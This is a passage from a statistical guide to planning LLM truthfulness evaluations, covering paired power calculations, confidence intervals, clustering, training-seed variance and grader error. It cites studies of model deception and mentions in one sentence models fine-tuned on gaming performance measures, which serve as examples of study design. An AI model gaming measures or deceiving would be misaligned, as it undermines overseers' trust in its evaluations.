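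The correlation varies a lot between pairs of models. Kotawala calculated it for adjacent models in a ranking of ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and found values from 0.45 to 0.99. The pair at 0.99, which seem from their names to be closely related, had 52 discordant questions, while the pair at 0.45 had 3,134.

A pilot can estimate the share of discordant questions, but a small one leaves a wide range. If 24 of 100 pilot questions are discordant, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 33%. Detecting a change of 2 pp would then require between about 3,300 and 6,500 questions.

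Without a pilot, a good starting point is the rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the variance of the paired difference is often close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that each test had a fairly predictable level of noise. For two variants with similar scores, the rule is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The standard error of the change is then about the same as that of either score, so anyone who knows the score p and the number of questions n can estimate the MDE as 2.8 times √( p(1 − p) / n ).

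In Wang's explanation, a model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question. Many questions are answered correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time, and a U-shaped curve (a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p) describes this pattern well. Under this curve, half of the variance of a result comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in the answers. If the same questions are easy and hard for both models, the half that comes from the questions cancels when one model's result is subtracted from the other's. The random halves don't cancel, and they add up to p(1 − p).

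This explanation must be incomplete. When Wang lowered the temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's word choice varies), differences between questions became the larger source of noise, but the total noise usually stayed near p(1 − p). Answers in which the model reasoned step by step were an exception.

Kotawala's data give the rule some independent support. Across 40 comparisons on four tests, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, and the middle half of the ratios fell between 1.60 and 2.75. A correlation of 0.5 would give a ratio of 2.

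The rule is less certain for truthfulness tests. Wang used only tests that score correctness, whereas TruthfulQA gives credit for declining to answer. Wang also left out clustering, which can raise the variance considerably. But two variants of one model probably agree more often than two unrelated models, so the rule would overstate the number of questions needed to compare them. The study of decoding methods discussed earlier is consistent with this. If its p-value of 0.021 for a gain of 3.1 pp came from McNemar's test or a similar test, about 120 of the 817 questions (15%) were discordant, compared with the 24% the rule predicts. At 15%, detecting a change of 2 pp takes about 2,900 questions instead of 4,700.

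Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to illustrate the value of pairing. At a score of 50%, two models need to differ by 11 pp for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison, but only by 8 pp in a typical paired one. Averaging repeated answers to each problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 pp. These figures are significance thresholds, at which power is only 50%, although Wang describes them as minimum detectable differences. For 80% power, the paired comparison has an MDE of 11 pp.

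Published results may be a better guide to the paired variance than any general rule. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a similar approach on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test for which many developers release results for every task. Qiu used the results of 10 randomly chosen systems to predict the extra uncertainty from drawing tasks from only a few software projects. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3% for the typical system among 119 others, though individual systems varied more. Nobody seems to have made the same check for the paired variance on a truthfulness test, but it would need only the question-by-question results of a few earlier comparisons.

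### The advice to use at least 1,000 questions

Miller recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which the formula gives 969. The example assumes a change of 3 percentage points, 80% power, a 5% false-positive rate and V = 1/9. Miller calls these inputs fictional but reasonable, and Qiu points out that the example was never checked against the spread of real results.

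The example seems to contain a slip. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9, and the comparison needs 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 would imply a correlation of 1/3. The slip makes the advice slightly more cautious than necessary.

The other assumption is that scores are fractional and have no randomness, like the exact probability that a model assigns to the correct option. This assumption matters much more and works in the opposite direction. Most tests with written answers instead grade a single answer to each question as true or false. When Miller adds the randomness of single answers in a later example, V rises from 1/9 to 4/9, so detecting 3 pp would take four times as many questions, almost 3,900. Wang's rule gives a lower figure, about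 2,100 at a score of 60%, because real models were less random than Miller assumes.

With single true-or-false answers, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a change of about 4 to 5 pp, but not 3 pp unless the variants agree unusually often. For new tests, 1,000 is still a much better round number than 100, but a developer with a particular decision to make should calculate how many questions it requires.

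### A calculator error that halves the sample

General-purpose power calculators rarely include the correlation ρ between two language models' scores. Multiplying a calculator's answer by 1 − ρ accounts for this correlation, but only if the answer is for a comparison of two independent groups.

Many calculators express the gap between two percentages as Cohen's h, which is the difference between 2 arcsin √pA and 2 arcsin √pB. The transformation is convenient because a transformed score has a variance of about 1/n wherever it lies between 0% and 100%. With K for the multiplier 7.85, three sample sizes follow:

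- K / h² for comparing one variant with a fixed target, such as 60%, since only one score has any error
- 2K / h² in each group for comparing two independent groups, since both scores have error
- 2K(1 − ρ) / h² for comparing two variants on the same questions

Kotawala shows that multiplying K / h² by 1 − ρ gives too few questions. For scores of 60% and 65% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028. A test with 515 questions would have a power of only about 51%, so a developer would miss the improvement about half the time.

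Kotawala says that three common sources (Cohen's textbook, the program G*Power and a two-group function in the R package pwr) return K / h² for each group, so their users will make this error. Other published figures don't fit that claim. For a comparison of 50% with 60%, h is about 0.20, K / h² is 194 and 2K / h² is 388. The MRC CBU table gives 389 per group, and *Sample Size & Power*, an online statistics guide, gives 388. An example in the *pwr vignette*, the package's own introduction, does match K / h² (a sample of 85 for an h of 0.305), but it tests a single coin against a fixed 50%. The error therefore seems to come from using a one-sample formula, and an ordinary two-group calculation seems to give the right answer once it is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

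Entering 50% and 60% into any calculator, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, shows how to adjust its answers. The correct multiplier is 1 − ρ if the result is near 388, or 2(1 − ρ) if it is near 194.

Kotawala also mistakenly calls Miller's sample-size formula unpaired. Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and its variance term subtracts the covariance between the two models. Correcting the formula for pairing would therefore count the benefit twice.

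### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

The formulas so far use a bell-curve approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT). That approximation is unreliable when there are too few results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measures the problem in simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Each simulation drew a true score at random between 0 and 100%, generated results, built an interval and checked whether it contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Resampling the questions with the bootstrap didn't solve the problem.

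One problem is that the usual 95% confidence interval is unreliable when the proportion of truthful answers is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 of the 21 questions in a TruthfulQA category truthfully, the interval runs from 86% to 104%, although the true rate can't exceed 100%. If it answers all 21 truthfully, the interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for a single score. One is the Wilson interval, from 1927. It contains every true score that would be compatible with the measured one, using the standard error that the true score would imply rather than the one calculated from the measured score. With p for the measured score and z = 1.96, it runs from

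( p + z²/2n − z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 20 true answers out of 21, the interval is 77% to 99%. For 21 out of 21, it is 85% to 100%.

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. It starts by assuming that all true scores from 0 to 100% are equally plausible, then updates on the test results. After S true answers and F false ones, the true score has a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 21, it also runs from 77% to 99%. Standard statistical software calculates both intervals. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide for normal use.

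For two variants tested on the same questions, they found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried did badly when there were few questions. Their paired Bayesian method weights many combinations of two true scores and a correlation by how well each combination predicts the observed pattern of agreement and disagreement. It gives an interval for the change and a direct estimate of the probability that the new variant is better. They also offer a simpler version that ignores the pairing, which is reasonable but gives wider intervals.

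Wang considers the bell curve acceptable above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues mention "a few hundred" in their full title but set no firm limit because it depends on the circumstances. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues' simulations include many models with true scores close to 0% or 100%, where the usual interval is at its worst. The shortfall is probably smaller for a model near 60%. In Kotawala's simulations, 500 questions were enough for scores from 50% to 90%. Since the Wilson interval takes no more work and is never much worse, a developer with a few hundred questions may as well use it.

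A better interval doesn't make a small test more sensitive. It only gives an honest account of how little the test has shown.

### The rule of three

Some developers want to know whether a model ever gives a certain kind of false answer, such as a dangerous drug dose. If the model gives no false answers on a test of 300 questions, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If the model gives false answers at a true rate of r, the chance that it gets through 300 independent questions without one is (1 − r)^300. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

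(1 − r)^300 = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − r) = −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that gives no false answers on 300 questions could therefore still answer 1 in 100 falsely. For n questions, the same argument gives an upper limit of 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. If a model gives no false answers on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the limit is 0.37%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 questions without a false answer.

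One false answer in 300 raises the upper confidence limit on the rate of false answers from 1% to about 1.6%. So a developer who plans to claim a rate below 1% from 300 questions needs the model to give no false answers at all. A model with a true rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of doing that. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be below about 0.07%. A developer who expects a few false answers should plan a test large enough to support the claim despite them.

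The limit of 1% is too low if the 300 questions are easier than those users ask, or if many of them are rewordings of each other.

### When to simulate

The formula also becomes unreliable when a comparison will produce only a few discordant questions. Suppose a developer hopes to reduce a model's rate of false answers from 2% to 1%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the old and new results. On a test of 300 questions, the formula predicts a power of 28%. But only about five questions will be discordant, and the exact version of McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than six, so its power is only about 10%. According to the formula, 80% power requires about 1,200 questions. The formula is nearly right at that size, where the exact test has a power of about 77%.

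Simulation avoids the approximation, and it can handle scores for which no simple formula exists, such as the combined scale for SimpleQA Verified or the share of false answers among attempted questions. For two variants with true-or-false results, it works as follows:

1. Choose the shares of questions on which both variants are truthful, only the old one is, only the new one is, and neither is. The difference between the two middle shares is the change to detect.
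2. Draw n questions at random according to these shares.
3. Apply the exact test that the real analysis will use, and note whether it reports a difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The proportion of runs that report a difference is the power.
5. Do the same with the two middle shares set equal, to check that the false-positive rate is close to 5%.

If the power is too low, the developer can increase n and run the simulation again. The standard error of an estimated power of 80% is 1.3 pp with 1,000 repetitions and 0.4 pp with 10,000. For a score that also counts declined answers, the developer needs nine shares instead of four, since each of the two variants can give a true answer, a false answer or none. Question-by-question results from an earlier comparison can provide realistic values for the shares.

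*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, a free Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates minimum detectable effects. It is modelled on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that many developers already know. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that underpowered experiments were common in language-processing research and released notebooks for power analysis in response. For several tasks in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests, most attempts to beat the best existing model used test sets too small to show an improvement reliably. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, the field's standard score.

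## Dividing answers among questions, wordings and training runs

The sample-size formula assumes that each new answer comes from a new question. Writing a question and checking its reference answer is expensive, whereas getting another answer from a model usually costs very little. A developer with 800 questions and enough money for 4,800 answers from each variant might therefore ask every question six times, or ask it once in each of six wordings. Either plan is better than asking each question once, but much worse than asking 4,800 different questions.

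### The variance budget

A new variant may no longer say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis but still repeat other misconceptions, so its advantage over the old variant differs from question to question. The advantage may also depend on whether the user asks "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" or "Can you get arthritis from cracking your knuckles?" Even with the same wording, both variants may give a true answer on one try and a false one on the next.

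Each of these effects adds its own variance to the measured difference:

- vQ is the variance of the difference from question to question, averaged over wordings
- vW is the variance of the difference between wordings of the same question
- vA is the variance between repeated answers to the same wording, added up over the two variants

With Q questions, W wordings of each question, and K answers to each wording from each variant,

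Var = vQ / Q + vW / (QW) + vA / (QWK).

The standard error of the change is the square root of Var, and the MDE at 80% power is 2.8 times that standard error. Extra answers shrink only the last term, extra wordings shrink the last two, and extra questions shrink all three. Grading errors add variance that this formula leaves out.

For example, let vQ = 0.06, vW = 0.06 and vA = 0.12. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a single paired difference when scores are near 60% and the correlation is 0.5.

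| Plan | Answers per variant | MDE |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 questions, one answer each | 4,800 | 2.0 pp |
| 800 questions in six wordings, one answer each | 4,800 | 3.0 pp |
| 800 questions in one wording, six answers each | 4,800 | 3.7 pp |
| 800 questions, one answer each | 800 | 4.9 pp |

The minimum detectable effect stays above 3.4 percentage points however many times the developer repeats the 800 questions in one wording, and above 2.4 points even with unlimited wordings. Only adding questions can bring it down to 2.0 points.

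Asking a question in a new wording is more useful than sampling another answer to the same wording, because it averages out the effect of the wording as well as the randomness in the answers. This advantage disappears if users only ever see one wording, as with a fixed list of questions on a help page. It also depends on every wording having the same true answer. A careless paraphrase can turn a false claim into a true one, which makes the reference answer wrong.

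The best number of wordings depends on costs. If a new question costs cQ and each wording of it costs cW to write, answer and grade, then the plan with the smallest variance for a fixed budget uses about

W = √( (cQ / cW) × (vW + vA) / vQ )

wordings per question. At $10 per question and $0.40 per wording, this is √(25 × 3), or about nine. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 735 questions in nine wordings, with an MDE of 2.9 pp. The same money would pay for 961 questions in one wording, with an MDE of 4.4 pp. The exact number isn't critical, since four wordings of 862 questions would give 3.1 pp. If the questions already exist, new ones cost no more than new wordings, and a developer should use up the distinct questions before repeating any of them.

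Miller warns against calculating a standard error from all the answers as though they were independent. For 800 questions answered six times each, doing so gives an MDE of 2.0 pp when the true value is 3.7 pp. When no difference exists, the analyst will still report one in about 29% of comparisons, instead of 5%. With six wordings of each question, this false positive rate is about 19%. The analyst can avoid the error by averaging the differences within each question and treating the 800 averages as the data.

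### How much repeated answers help

Repeated answers help most when much of the variance comes from the answers. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, at commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 1, randomness in the answers usually adds more variance to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers, which means the answers contributed at least 80% of the variance.

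If 80% of the 0.24 in the earlier example came from the answers, asking 800 questions six times would give an MDE of 2.8 pp instead of 3.7 pp. The benefit can be even larger for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers. With one answer per problem, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

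Collecting several answers to each question might help less on a test like TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it on nearly every try.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten cuts the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 pp. He assumed the variances instead of measuring them, with three quarters of the total variance coming from differences among answers to the same question. Even unlimited answers would only lower the MDE to 6.6 pp. One answer to each of 1,980 questions, the same total as ten answers to each of 198, would lower it to 4.2 pp. He advises adding answers only until their variance, divided by the number of answers per question, is small compared with the variance between questions. With the illustrative variances used above, four answers to each of 800 questions give an MDE of 3.8 pp, and a fifth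 and sixth would lower it only slightly.

Some multiple-choice tests don't need repeated answers. If the model answers without reasoning first, the developer can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This takes a single pass and removes the randomness of sampling answers.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove that randomness, unless the developer wants to study the model at the lower temperature. In his earlier example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At the normal temperature, the total variance of 1/4 consists of 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from single answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every question scores either 0 or 1. This removes the variance from the answers but triples the variance between questions to 1/4. The total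 for single answers is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

This fits Wang's finding that lowering the temperature usually leaves the total noise about the same. Lowering it can also shift the score. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from a third to 100%, the model averages 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

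More averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough repeats, a test will detect this difference. Whether a gain of 1 pp justifies switching models still depends on the smallest change worth detecting.

### Estimating the three variances

A pilot can supply the three variances if it includes at least two wordings per question and at least two answers per wording from each variant:

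1. For each wording and each variant, calculate the variance of the K scores, dividing by K − 1. Average these variances over all the wordings, separately for each variant, and add the two averages. The result is vA.
2. For each wording, subtract the old variant's average score from the new variant's. Calculate the variance of these differences within each question, dividing by W − 1, and average over the questions. Subtract vA/K to get vW.
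3. Average the differences within each question and calculate the variance of these averages across questions. Subtract vW/W + vA/(WK) to get vQ.

The subtractions are necessary because averages of a few random answers differ by chance even when the underlying differences are equal. On MATH500 with five answers per problem, Wang found that omitting this kind of correction left an error of about 70% in the estimated variance between questions. Resampling up to 2,000 questions did not reduce the error. If a subtraction gives a negative result, researchers usually set that variance to zero.

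Some developers instead run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. This measures only the randomness in the answers, and does so imprecisely. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level results.

### Clusters and the design effect

Wordings of one question form a cluster, as do questions about one passage or one country. Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance. For clusters of m results each,

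design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r,

where r, the intraclass correlation, measures how strongly results in the same cluster move together. It runs from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are all the same.

With six wordings and the illustrative variances, r is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25 and the design effect is 2.25. The 4,800 answers therefore give about as much precision as 2,100 answers to separate questions. If all six answers to a question use the same wording, r is 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, and the equivalent number is about 1,400.

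A single large cluster of related questions can substantially increase a test's variance. The original SimpleQA has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. If the differences on those questions have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and all the other questions are independent, the variance for the whole test rises by about a third.

Real clusters differ in size, and their correlation is usually unknown. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this problem and which work directly from the results. For a comparison of two variants:

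1. Calculate the difference for each question, and subtract the average difference for the whole test.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

When scores on questions within a cluster are positively correlated, their deviations from the mean add up instead of canceling, so the squared cluster totals are large and the clustered standard error exceeds the ordinary one. The two standard errors are close if the scores are uncorrelated.

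Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in ten languages. MGSM is the closest of the three to a test with several wordings per question, and its ratio corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. These ratios are for single scores, and clustering may be weaker in a paired comparison, where the difficulty that both models share cancels out.

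Clustering was far stronger in Qiu's experiment with GSM-Symbolic, a test that creates many versions of grade-school mathematics problems by changing details such as names and numbers. The pattern behind each set of versions is called a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the score varied from draw to draw:

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
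|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 pp | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 pp | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 pp | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 pp | 51% |

The intervals were about equally wide in every row, so their width did not show that the score had become less reliable. With an intraclass correlation of about 0.74, as here, going from five to ten versions of each template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The experiment tested one small model on mathematics and measured the spread of a single score. Qiu also averaged 16 answers to each problem, which removes most of the answer noise and makes the correlation higher than it would be for single answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project form a cluster, the median correlation was about 0.03. The correlation between wordings of a truthfulness question could fall anywhere in this range, so a developer who plans to use several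 wordings should estimate it in a pilot. For GSM-Symbolic, pilots with 15 or more original questions gave fairly reliable predictions, and smaller pilots gave much worse ones.

A pilot is especially useful when the main test has few clusters. Resampling whole clusters with the bootstrap is an alternative to clustered standard errors, but it needs enough clusters to show how much they differ. Qiu's bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with 10. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated in a separate pilot worked better. Those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for the designs with several versions per template.

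If any new edition of TruthfulQA would contain the same categories in the same proportions, differences between categories add no sampling variation, and the categories need not be treated as clusters. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Drawing all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations nearly tripled the standard deviation of the score, and keeping the mix fixed eliminated the increase. For TruthfulQA, clustering questions that test the same misconception makes more sense than clustering whole categories.

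### A prompt template shared by every question

Many tests surround every question with the same text, such as an instruction to answer in one sentence or a few sample answers. This text is also called a template, but it covers the whole test, whereas each GSM-Symbolic template covers one set of problems. If a prompt template raises both variants' scores by 4 pp, the difference between them stays the same, but if it helps the new variant more than the old, it changes the measured difference on every question at once.

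If the effect on the difference varies between templates with a variance of vT, and the developer uses T templates, the total variance gains a term vT / T, which adding questions doesn't reduce. For example, if the standard deviation between templates is 1 pp, the standard error of the difference with a single template can't fall below 1 pp, so the MDE stays above 2.8 pp however many questions the developer adds. With 4,800 questions answered once each, the MDE is 3.4 pp, compared with 2.0 pp if the effect didn't vary between templates.

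The developer can use more templates without collecting more answers. For example, it can write five and assign each question to one of them at random, giving both variants the same template for each question. This lowers the MDE to 2.3 pp. Comparing the change under each template also gives a rough idea of whether the result depends on one of them.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) took this approach further in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, a study of deception. They generated 1,000 logic puzzles for each condition, had a language model rephrase the question in each puzzle, and gave the same rephrased set to every model they tested. Since each puzzle had its own phrasing, an odd phrasing could distort the result for only one puzzle in a thousand.

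A single template is the right choice when the claim is about a product that uses it. If a bank's chatbot always runs with the same system prompt, the bank wants its measurement to include that prompt's effect. The extra variance between templates matters when the developer claims that the new version is more truthful in general.

### Counting independent units

The number of answers in a study can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. One experiment used 20 mostly factual questions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories. Each question had three versions, one neutral and two with an added cue. For the goldfish question, the user praised the model in one cued version and blamed it in the other. Each model answered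 each version 20 times, which gave 1,200 answers per model.

Repeating the study to check a claim about factual questions in general would require new questions, each with its own framings and answers. The study's independent units are therefore its 20 questions, each with 3 framings and 20 answers per framing. Testing more models on the same 20 questions wouldn't add independent units.

The variance formula shows how much the difference matters. If a truthfulness test had this design and the illustrative variances from above, its MDE would be

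2.8 × √( 0.06/20 + 0.06/60 + 0.12/1,200 ) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 pp. An analyst who treated the 1,200 answers as independent would calculate 4.0 pp. The repetition does help somewhat, since 20 questions asked once would have an MDE of 31 pp.

Graham and colleagues treat the 20-question experiment as a consistency check on their main results, which use 175 questions with 20 answers each. They calculated the intervals for those main results by resampling questions, not answers. In the smaller experiment, every leading model they tested took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, while two models fine-tuned on insecure code and on gaming performance measures did so on none. Twenty questions are enough to establish a gap that wide, but not a gain of 3 percentage points in truthfulness.

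The framings in this study differ from question to question, so their effects partly average out. If the researchers had used the same three framings throughout, each would have acted like a shared prompt template, and three would have been a small sample of framings.

Wu and colleagues used many more units, with 1,000 separate puzzles per condition. They also asked each question in reverse (whether one person can't contact another) and asked follow-up questions in the same conversation. These extra questions measure different things about the same puzzle, so the count stays at 1,000. All the puzzles have the same form, a list of who can contact whom and a question about whether a message could get from one person to another. The large number of puzzles makes the result precise for this kind of puzzle, but it can't show how the models behave on other tasks.

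### Variation between training runs

A developer who compares two finished models can treat both as fixed, because users will get those exact models. But testing whether a training method makes models more truthful requires several models from each method. Training involves random choices, including the order of the examples, so repeating it with the same data and settings produces a somewhat different model.

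In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. They trained it three times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. On 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured from single runs.

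The reported sampling error for a test of this size is ±3.4 pp, and the reported variation between runs is roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 pp is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 pp, and the standard deviation between runs is closer to two and a half times that. But three runs give only a rough estimate of this standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 pp. The model with the low score also failed to answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its low score may reflect an occasional training failure rather than ordinary variation between runs.

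Asking more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Wang points out that a training seed, unlike the randomness in individual answers, can affect many questions together. If the standard deviation between runs is s and the developer trains one model with each method, this variation alone gives the difference between the two models a standard deviation of √2 × s. The MDE for the methods is then at least 2.8 × √2 × s, or about 4s. If s were 1 pp, even a test with unlimited questions couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about 4 pp between the methods.

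The MDE is about twice s with five models per method and about three times s with three. These figures account for the developer having to estimate s from the same few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 pp and 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 pp, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 pp, both more than they could afford. The only effect on accuracy they still stand by, a 6.9 pp difference between training recipes, comes from a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

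Their results concern Greek reasoning, and the variation could be much smaller for a truthfulness test or a lighter form of training. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and found statistically significant differences more often than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but less often on HellaSwag. Similarly, the gap of 3.5 standard errors between the two SWE-bench training runs after averaging is good evidence that the resulting models differ, but weak evidence that one training method is better than the other.

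If training is expensive, a developer can at least train several models with the old method to estimate s, and then judge whether the new method's gain is large compared with s. When several models from each method are available, they should all answer the same questions. Each additional model then provides another answer to every question, which reduces the need for repeated answers from each model.

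## Allowing for grading errors

The formulas so far treat every verdict of true or false as correct, but real graders accept some false answers and reject some true ones. If they do so equally often for both variants, a real improvement looks smaller than it is and takes more questions to detect. If their errors favor one variant, it can appear more truthful than the other when it isn't.

### How a test decides what is true

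In a multiple-choice test, the only grading errors are mistakes in the answer key. Written answers need a grader who can recognize a true statement when it is worded in an unfamiliar way.

Lin and colleagues graded the original TruthfulQA answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. They assigned each answer one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true", each with a preset truth score, and passed answers that scored at least 0.5. A subjective answer scored 0.5 and passed, while one that contradicted itself scored 0.49 and failed. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer, so the grading depended heavily on the reference answers. The raters for *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) depended on reference answers even more. They received trusted answers to each question and were told they didn't have to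 search for anything else, so a mistake in those answers would carry over into the grades.

People also make errors when they label claims. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three sources of error: the item, stable differences between people, and inconsistency within one person. In its example of inconsistency, someone labels "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another. Repeated labels from the same person average out inconsistency, and labels from more people average out personal tendencies, but neither helps with a claim whose wording misleads everyone.

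To save labor, Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that grades answers, on about 22,000 labeled examples. It agreed with the human verdict on 80% to 96% of answers from model families left out of its training, depending on the model and prompt.

A grader can have a high rate of agreement with human labels even if it can't tell true answers from false ones. When GPT-3 ran with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, only 12.5% of its answers were true, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the human labels 87.5% of the time. On the human participant's answers, a grader that accepted everything would have agreed 94% of the time, more than GPT-judge's 89.5%. A useful description of a grader therefore includes both its sensitivity (Se), the share of true answers it accepts, and its specificity (Sp), the share of false answers it rejects.

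### Disputed answers in TruthfulQA

An outside validator, who spent less than two minutes on each question, disagreed with 7% of TruthfulQA's reference answers. Lin and colleagues think about half of those cases were real disagreements. They also marked 6% of a human participant's answers false, and suspect that a third of these were disagreements too. They roughly estimate that people who had read the instructions would dispute the grading on 2% to 6% of questions. They reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous, but doubt that a test with informal questions can get disagreement below 0.5%. *HalluLens* (2025) also warns of wrong or outdated reference answers in TruthfulQA.

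A wrong answer key reverses the verdict on both variants. If a random share e of the keys is wrong, the difference between variants is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 6%, a true gain of 3 pp appears as 2.6 pp, and a model that answered every question truthfully would score 94%. Outdated keys are worse because their errors aren't random. They penalize the variant with more recent knowledge, so an update that teaches a model new facts could lower its score.

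### When the grader treats both variants alike

Suppose a variant's true score is p. The grader accepts a share Se of its true answers and a share 1 − Sp of its false ones, so the measured score is

m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p.

If Se and Sp are the same for both variants, the constant 1 − Sp cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference.

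With Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.90, the factor is 0.85, so a true gain of 3 pp is measured as 2.55 pp. This shrinkage is hard to notice from the scores. A true score of 60% is measured as 61%, because the false answers that the grader accepts roughly offset the true ones it rejects.

The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.85², or roughly 1.4, if the variance V stays the same. That is nearly the case when the variants answer separate sets of questions. In a paired comparison, the growth depends on whether the grader makes the same mistakes on both variants:

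- If the mistakes are independent, they create extra discordant questions. At a correlation of 0.5 and scores near 60%, V rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and detecting a gain of 3 pp takes about 3,600 questions instead of 2,100. The MDE on TruthfulQA's 817 questions rises from 4.8 to 6.3 pp.
- If the grader always gives both variants the same verdict when both answers are true or both are false, it creates no extra discordant questions, and the requirement grows only to about 2,500.

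A developer who knows Se and Sp can recover the true difference by dividing the measured difference by Se + Sp − 1. The developer also has to divide the standard error by this factor, so the correction doesn't make the result more significant.

### When the grader favors one variant

Suppose 40% of each variant's answers are false, and the grader accepts false answers from the new variant at a rate 3 pp higher than from the old one. The new variant's measured score is then 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 pp higher, although the two variants are equally truthful.

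Adding questions makes this problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around 1.2 pp instead of the true difference of zero. At the usual variance of 0.24, a comparison on 817 questions would report a significant difference about 11% of the time, although the planned false-positive rate is 5%. The rate rises to 41% with 5,000 questions and 93% with 20,000.

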